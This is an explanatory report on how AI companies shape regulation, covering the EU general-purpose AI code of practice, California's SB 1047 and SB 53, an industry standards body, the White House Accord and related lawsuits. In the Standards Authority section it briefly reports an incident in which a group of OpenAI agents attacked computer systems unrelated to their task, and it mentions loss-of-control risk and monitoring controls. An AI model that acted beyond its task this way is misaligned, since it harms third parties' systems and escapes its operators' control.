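Companies can also use their safety work as an argument against binding rules. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety and privacy techniques can help a company both avoid a law and try to change it, two strategies that the legal scholar Tim Wu had distinguished. For example, federated learning trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that such techniques would make it impossible to give regulators direct access to some systems' training data, as the draft AI Act required.

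Yew and Judge's main example of an effort to change the law concerns evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out what a model can do. Developers have promised to add safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of dangerous capability, and these promises depend on the tests being reliable. Yet when California's legislature considered an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation was so new that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had earlier told a US agency that government should concentrate on developing the science. According to Yew and Judge, companies present evaluation as rigorous enough to justify voluntary commitments but too immature to justify binding law.

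Their argument also covers the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages. When developers help pay for independent research on evaluation, evaluation becomes more credible, and voluntary promises based on it then look sufficient, even if every grant goes to an excellent and honest researcher.

The two positions that Yew and Judge contrast can be consistent, because a test can be accurate enough to justify precautions but not a ban. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten dangerous models but also raises a false alarm for two out of ten safe ones. A developer could sensibly add safeguards after every alarm, because a false alarm would waste only some time and money. But a law banning the release of any model that failed the test would wrongly block a fifth of the safe models.

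But this defence applies only to rules that depend on exact test results. A legislature could require developers to run tests and publish what they find without setting a pass mark, and an immature science is no reason to keep results secret. A company can consistently use the argument to oppose fixed limits if it accepts a duty to publish. If it opposes both while telling customers that its tests show its model is safe, it is much closer to what Yew and Judge describe.

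Yew and Judge's other important example is open-source releases. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk uses and a few other categories. Google got much of what it asked for, but university researchers and volunteer programmers also had reasons to want an exemption. Yew and Judge add that the term "open source" is vague enough for companies to stretch, and that news outlets repeated Meta's description of its Llama models as open source although others disputed it.

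They also object to how companies describe alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended. In Anthropic's method Constitutional AI, one AI system checks another's answers against written principles. Documents from the European Parliament's Archives Unit described this as ensuring that the system follows the rules. Officials who take this description literally may think they no longer need people to check the results.

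Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail or that companies developed them in bad faith. This makes their argument fair but hard to test, because a company that does safety research could be accused of pre-empting regulation, and a company that does none could be accused of something worse. Their examples show that companies have used safety work to argue for lighter rules, but not how often legislators accepted the argument or whether the rules they rejected would have made anyone safer.

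### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Each kind of evidence is best at detecting different things:

| Question | Filings | Comments | Interviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies lobby heavily on AI? | Yes, and spending is rising fast | Not covered | Yes, in 13 of 17 | Rarely mentioned by Reuters |
| Do they shape how officials see the issue? | Not covered | Not tested | Yes, in 15 of 17 | Common, but without evidence of effect |
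| Do they overwhelm officials with information? | Not covered | Companies cite fewer sources at equal length | Mentioned in one of 17 | Not a category |
| Has their influence changed a rule? | Not covered | Not tested | Most saw no capture in early 2024 | Not tested |

The sources appear to conflict most sharply over lobbying. Lobbying appeared in about two of the 75 Reuters articles, although the number of AI lobbyists was growing quickly at the time and most of the interviewed experts considered advocacy important. The best explanation is that routine lobbying is not news. Reuters will report a chief executive's meeting with a prime minister, but not a lobbyist's routine visit to a congressional office. Relying on news stories alone would therefore lead readers to underestimate ordinary lobbying and overestimate dramatic confrontations.

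The interviews, the press analysis, and Yew and Judge all suggest that companies put much of their effort into shaping how officials understand AI before anyone drafts a rule. Susan Yackee similarly found that early private contact helped people change transport rules. In the EU, for example, SOMO reports that 37 of the 56 members of the Commission's first expert group on AI represented the technology industry. Critics say this is why the AI Act relies on technical standards and treats AI like a consumer product. But the EU already regulated many other products that way, so the Commission might have chosen the same approach with a different group.

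The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Birhane and colleagues and Yew and Judge both cite Wei and colleagues, and Tran and colleagues cite all three. Several of the studies rely on counts by Public Citizen or Corporate Europe Observatory, and SOMO interviewed a Corporate Europe Observatory researcher about the AI Act. If one of those groups misjudged an episode, several studies could repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it.

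Most of this research points to attempts at corrosive capture, meaning pressure for weaker rules or none. The experts feared weak regulation, and nearly all the arguments in the news stories were against regulating. There is much less evidence of developers seeking rules that only they can afford to follow. But the interviews took place in early 2024 and the Reuters articles stop in March 2025, before Anthropic helped to fund a campaign for stricter rules and before Cohere's chief executive accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel. Few AI rules existed during the period studied, so researchers had little chance of finding large developers using them against smaller rivals.

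## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers better evidence of industry influence than most AI rules do. The three drafts and the final text of July 2025 are public, campaign groups obtained some of the companies' lobbying papers, and the people who wrote the third draft explained why they had changed the second.

### What the code does

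The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. The Act says little about how to do this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the lack of detail to the idea of general-purpose AI entering the negotiations late. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* blames lobbying, and reports that Meta alone sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. Both explanations may be right.

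The code supplies the missing detail in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models generally, and the safety and security chapter only to those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, although the final text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* by Zacherl (2025), one of the drafters, warns that following it is not conclusive evidence. A company that refuses to sign must find another way to convince the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces these rules. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) expect this to take much more work, which limits how much a company can gain by threatening not to sign.

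### Who wrote it

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, among them computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, and four working groups then discussed each draft. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters received 427 submissions before they began writing, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

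Model providers, the companies the code would cover, also had their own workshops with the chairs. The official reason, given in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, is that providers are the code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and a fourth round was scheduled for late March 2025. Susan Yackee's study of American transport rules suggests that contact before a first draft is especially useful to those who have it.

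The special treatment had some basis in law. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act gives providers the leading role in drawing up the code and everyone else a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible "compromise", because the AI Office also admitted civil society groups, though the Act did not require it to.

### The charge of structural advantage

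At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl accused the largest technology companies of using "structural advantages" to weaken the code. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, is based on interviews with participants, many of them anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

The report's evidence about access is fairly strong. Nearly half of the companies invited to the provider workshops, fifteen in all, were American. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to participants, never received the minutes that organisers had promised. In the working groups, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments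 during a meeting, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. A paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, makes a similar complaint, that members of civil society led the working groups. Developers were indeed a small minority in the plenary, but a small group that meets the drafters directly can easily have more influence than hundreds of people voting on questions.

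The Commission denied the charge. In Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesman said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the provider workshops. The Commission could have defended the workshops by arguing that drafters need to hear from the companies that will have to carry out the measures, but that would not explain why other participants did not receive the minutes.

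Two later assessments were more favourable. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called the process transparent and inclusive, but also asked the AI Office to publish a report on how the process had handled lobbying and which meetings should be open. The European policy committee of the ACM, a professional body for computer scientists, reported in *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the drafters had adopted several of its recommendations. So organisations outside the provider workshops could change at least some points in the text.

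The most serious complaint about access came from Nemitz and Oueslati, who wrote on 30 June 2025 that in the last few months of drafting the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and sole access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, so he may have had good sources, but the article does not name them. If the claim is true, those companies could object to wording that nobody else had seen.

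### The consultants

MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* reported that outside consultants would manage the drafting process. The Commission awarded the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 for helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Accenture, which sells AI services with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, had bought Intellera. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business.

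In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that they argued the Commission must reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. In a similar case in 2020, the Ombudsman had criticised the Commission for hiring the investment company BlackRock to study banking rules, and the EU later changed its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, as the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration* explains.

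The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the 2025 complaint, and the final code came out about five weeks after the groups announced the complaint. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the contractors. The consultants' role matters most. Insiders said they organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A slanted summary of several hundred submissions could influence a draft without anyone noticing, but the groups offered no evidence that this happened.

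### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft, in December 2024, added a category of risks that companies need only consider.

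Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask governments to move discrimination into the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated. The shared wording suggests a common source, but that source could also have been a trade association's template.

The third draft, of March 2025, took discrimination off the list of risks that companies had to assess, as the companies had asked. Four risks remained on the list: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which now included automated AI research. A company had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities. The change also removed an outside check. Civil society groups pointed out in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that external assessors would examine only the risks a company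 had itself identified.

The chairs gave a different reason for the change, writing that some of the risks they had removed were serious but that other parts of the AI Act and laws on data protection and online platforms dealt with them better. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides. It covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, which favours leaving out discrimination against job applicants, because a much weaker model can do that too. But it also lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that make a risk systemic. CAIDP, a policy group, had asked in its comments on the second draft for large-scale violations of fundamental rights to be named as a systemic risk, so the chairs knew that well-informed people disagreed with the companies.

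The final code kept the four compulsory risks. It also requires signatories to follow a structured process to look for others, starting from broad types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights. This restored a little of what the critics had lost in March, though each company still decides which other risks it has found.

### External evaluation

Companies had long opposed compulsory checks by outsiders. During the negotiations over the AI Act in 2023, Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the rules for general-purpose AI models. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry also resisted including external evaluation in the code.

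They did not get the external testing requirement removed. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft as requiring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or others. The third draft and the final code kept the requirement, although Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes earlier discussions about dropping it.

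The drafters eased the requirement for external assessment. In notes to the third draft, the chairs said companies would have until November 2025 to find an evaluator because stakeholders doubted there were enough qualified ones. Companies could reject an evaluator who would not protect trade secrets. A company that found nobody suitable could go ahead without an external assessment if it accounted for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The chairs also exempted models that were about as safe as one already on the market.

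To use the last exemption, a company had to show that its model scored no higher than the existing one on tests of the relevant capabilities, so a model that set a new record in cyberattacks would still need an outside evaluator. The exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator is more worrying, because a company that would prefer not to be tested has little reason to search hard. To try to address this, the third draft included provisions for early searches and a public call lasting at least two weeks.

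The worry about too few evaluators was reasonable, since the British and American government testing bodies were small and few private organisations did such work. Other stakeholders asked the chairs to make the measure stricter, and the chairs agreed to some of their changes, including clearer requirements for evaluators' skills and access. The chairs also extended the time that companies must keep records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36.

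### Copyright

The companies fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' association, told the Swedish government that the copyright chapter was "make or break". Google and Microsoft objected that the second draft would "reverse the burden of proof" by making them show that they had complied.

The main changes between the second and third drafts favored the companies. The second draft's wording comes from the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

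| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from third parties | Check the data's copyright status and whether the supplier had lawful access, using random samples if assurances are too weak | Make reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers that gathered the data obeyed websites' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what to leave alone |
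| Piracy websites | Exclude widely known ones | Exclude those that European courts or public authorities have identified |
| Summary of the company's copyright policy | Publish it | Encouraged to publish it |
| Information about crawlers | Publish it | Take reasonable measures to let copyright owners obtain it |

The second draft was already fairly mild. Companies had to make only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" on third-party data and did not need to check each work. Corporate Europe Observatory also overstates one of the changes when it reports that a ban on infringing uses of a model became a promise of reasonable efforts to limit infringing output. These were separate measures in the second draft, and the third merged them. Companies still had to ban infringing uses in their terms of service. The drafters instead weakened the other measure, on preventing models from reproducing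 the works they had trained on, from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts".

The final code dropped the measure on third-party data, a clear gain for the companies. But it strengthened the measure on output, which now requires technical safeguards against reproducing protected works. Its preamble also acknowledges that copyright law requires prior consent unless an exception applies, a principle that the third draft's preamble had left out.

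### Signatures and the first year

By March 2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Microsoft and Mistral also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the final text existed, so it cannot have based its refusal on that text. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that some officials measured the code's success by whether big companies signed, which gave those companies a reason to hold out for changes. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

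The AI Office's power to enforce the rules began in 2026 for new models and will begin in 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Enforcement is so recent that there is little evidence yet of what the code has changed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories were more transparent overall, but almost entirely because they said more about how people may use their models. They disclosed no more about training data or computing costs. The comparison does not test compliance, because the code lets companies withhold much of that information from the public and give it to the AI Office only on request.

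In early 2026 the code came under scrutiny over its treatment of energy use. The AI Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the Commission answered that it could only approve or reject the code as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the resulting inquiry, in which the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain that position and to meet by 20 March 2026. If the Commission is right, officials cannot fix one weak clause without reopening the whole code. The chairs had recommended a full review every two years, so the first would fall in 2027.

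### Was it capture?

The changes on discrimination and copyright partly meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The lobbying papers show what the companies wanted, and the next draft included much of it.

But other pressures pushed the same way. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had criticised the AI Act, and the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden". The American vice-president attacked EU regulation the same month. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) wrote that the code faced a difficult political situation because the Commission's priorities had shifted to simpler rules. The US government's letter against the code reportedly arrived in April, which would have been too late to affect the third draft, but it could have affected the final text. Companies had helped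 to create some of this pressure, so its effects are hard to separate from those of lobbying.

It is harder still to show that the changes went against the public interest. Whether the code should cover discrimination depends on how well other laws deal with it, and the copyright dispute involves a trade-off between authors' income and the cost of training models. The energy clause is a clearer possible example because the Act states what the public interest requires. Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed environmental reporting in 2023, but there is no public evidence that they asked for this exemption in the code.

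The evidence therefore suggests that the companies had substantial influence, and possibly that there was weak corrosive capture on copyright. It does not support strong capture, because the code still requires outside evaluation and incident reports, and many of its critics stayed in the process because they feared it would be weaker without them. There is also little sign of entry-barrier capture, since the drafters gave small companies lighter duties and Meta, one of the largest companies, refused to sign. The minutes of the provider workshops and records of any bilateral meetings in the spring of 2025 would best show whether the companies' requests or the chairs' own reasoning came first.

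## The United States: from California's bills to a standards body run by the developers

Every large developer tried to influence the EU's single drafting process at once, but in the United States developers have argued over a series of bills and agreements, often taking conflicting public positions. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the first contests took place in the states.

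### Two California bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have made the developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
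| Safety plan | Write one, publish an edited copy and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | A share of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

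OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators amended it.

Wiener made several of the changes Anthropic wanted. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause one. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for careless safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while OpenAI and Meta still opposed it.

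Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked a panel of experts for advice, and in June 2025 it recommended starting with transparency. SB 53 broadly followed that advice. An earlier version also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025, shortly before the final vote.

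Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that month. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, two trade associations that large technology companies support, opposed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with federal testers.

The industry split on both bills, so no single trade association could have spoken for all of it. The split also makes corrosive capture hard to prove. California ended up with weaker rules, as most of the industry wanted, but Newsom's panel had also recommended something close to the final text. The removal of the audit requirement is better evidence of capture, since technology companies had fought compulsory audits before, but the public record does not show which company, if any, persuaded legislators to remove it.

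SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which supported the bill and said at the time that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other frontier developers already followed. This resembles the tactic that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory. But a company that sincerely thought those practices were good and wanted its rivals to follow them would do the same.

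Anthropic has since asked for stricter rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that the company had helped to pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He proposed compulsory technical tests of frontier models under a regime like the FAA's. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's legislative proposal included fines that were linked to a company's global revenue and would rise with repeated violations. Anthropic also wanted state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous, whereas TechNet and ITI support a federal framework that would replace state rules.

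### Washington against the states

The White House also opposed state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, HB 286, that copied SB 53's thresholds and added child protection plans for popular chatbots. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote the bill, and a House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. The administration may have been acting on the industry's wishes, but it also had its own reasons to want a single national policy.

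The main federal alternative is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and others. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements vary with a developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The audits go beyond SB 53. But Broadband Breakfast reports that section 9(b) would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. SB 53 consists mainly of duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to a summary Trahan issued on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand. A company could therefore support the bill because it wants audits everywhere or wants to be rid of California's law, and only its position on section 9(b) would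 show which.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, finds growing agreement on the outlines of frontier AI regulation but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope, the kind of detail that has often stopped legislation.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He told The Straits Times that its funding would have to "mostly come from industry" because it would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were soon discussing a standards body in private. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that these talks began before the companies' leaders publicly called for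 restraint in September.

The first of those calls came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

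His plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis supported the call to slow down.

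On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the standards body. The companies had wanted the federal government to oversee it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

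There is no good evidence that the Authority exists yet, though some accounts can give the impression that it does. The Information's sources hoped for a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of the later announcements by the government or the companies' leaders amounts to a launch, and the auditors that six companies promised in December to hire will work for those companies under a different agreement. Nobody has announced the Authority's chief executive, its rules for admitting members or its enforcement powers.

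Without federal oversight, the Authority would lack the compulsory membership and SEC supervision that FINRA has, so a developer could decline to join, or leave after a bad result.

Oversight also gives a self-regulator some protection from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private wires to two Texas dealers without telling the dealers why. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. An Authority that refused to certify a rival's model would risk similar liability if no public agency could hear an appeal.

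### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The title uses the administration's new official term for AI. The Accord is one page long, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

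1. controls that monitor its models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and stopping models from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

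The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time. But it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both claim to have complied even if their auditors looked for entirely different things.

One of the regulated companies seems to have started the drafting. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026), which retells that report, says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed his worries about AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner. Zuckerberg then agreed with Jensen Huang of Nvidia to draw up principles, and sent a draft to other executives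 before the White House meeting. Huang helped win their support. The account relies on an unnamed source, so the details may be wrong, but the short text and timetable are consistent with it.

If the account is right, the companies wrote more of their own rules here than in Brussels, where outsiders did the drafting and other organisations could comment. They did not act through the Frontier Model Forum. Four of its six members signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nvidia and xAI signed but do not belong to the Forum. Chief executives who can settle a text among themselves in a week have little need for an association to lobby for them.

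Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might act against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor. But no agency has the job of checking that the companies keep their promises.

On 3 December the administration set deadlines. Reuters reported that by 31 December the companies must form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies only "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted, though the companies will decide what counts as a minimum standard.

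The table compares these instruments with the two laws or bills closest to them. The last row covers Amodei's proposals for binding legislation, published on 30 November.

| Instrument | Main requirements | Who wrote it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Public safety plans and incident reports | State legislators, after advice from the governor's panel | California's attorney general |
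| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports | Members of Congress from both parties | Nobody unless Congress passes it |
| Standards Authority, planned | Standards for tests and incident reports, certified auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided |
| White House Accord, signed | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Reportedly Zuckerberg, with Huang's help | Nobody |
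| Amodei's principles, an essay | Risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators and limits on pace | Anthropic's chief executive | A public body, if Congress gave it the power |

### The charge that the leaders want to shut others out

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, made the best-known accusation of entry-barrier capture in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. He later welcomed the Accord, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. These positions are consistent if he objects to binding laws. But his support for the Accord is hard to reconcile with his charge of capture, because an agreement that the largest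 companies write for themselves is at least as open to abuse as a state law.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made his "cartel" accusation on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and asked "who gets to participate" in writing the guardrails. The accusation fits the Authority, since three companies are designing it and the reports describe no way for Cohere to take part. It fits SB 53 less well, because a law meant to burden small rivals would not normally exempt them, and SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Utah's bill had the same cut-off, and the FRONTIER Act's duties also depend on size.

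In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when this got it accused of regulatory capture. An article in Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for rules that reduce the burden on smaller, non-frontier companies. The exemptions support his position, but they do not help a company that is growing towards the threshold or one whose large customers expect it to meet the same standards anyway.

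The latter is the more serious danger with the Authority. If banks and hospitals bought only models from certified developers, certification would become a condition of doing business without any law requiring it. Something similar happened in the American construction industry, where local governments routinely adopt the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. In 1980 steel companies packed the association's annual meeting with new members, whose only job was to vote against approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and they narrowly won. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel producers were not immune from antitrust law merely because they hoped to influence public codes. The steel companies had raised safety concerns about plastic, which shows how well a safety argument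 can serve a commercial purpose, though not every safety argument does.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Gomez fears that the leading companies will keep rivals out, while the subscribers say the companies have agreed to hold back improvements that paying customers would otherwise receive.

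American antitrust law requires an agreement, and competitors do not make one merely by saying similar things in public. Altman could have endorsed Amodei's essay because he agreed with it. The private talks before 12 September might interest the subscribers' lawyers more, though the reports describe them as being about standards, not how fast to train models. Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

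The companies cannot easily defend an agreement to slow down by showing that slowing down is safer. A professional body of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the engineers could not excuse a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Courts usually treat product standards more leniently because they weigh the standards' benefits against the harm to competition. The Authority's testing standards would therefore probably be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down.

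On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a second lawsuit, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, over the danger that people will lose control of AI systems. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* quotes their demand that the court stop an "unlawful path to disaster". The groups accused the companies of unlawfully refusing to be careful, whereas the first suit, filed within the previous two months, had accused the same leading companies of unlawfully agreeing to slow down. Neither suit is evidence that the companies broke the law, but executives facing both might want Congress to say what is allowed.

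### The charge that voluntary schemes keep law away

Many critics worry more that the Accord and the Authority will take the place of law than that they will create barriers to rivals. Basu writes that the Accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of AI safety failures. Sacks treated it as achieving the goal, while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, but he had reportedly begun work on it after talking to the Speaker about his concerns over regulation. If he hoped the Accord would reduce pressure for a law, it has at least given legislators who oppose one something to cite.

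In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when it proposed slowing down. A leading company may gain from a rule that holds everyone to the same pace.

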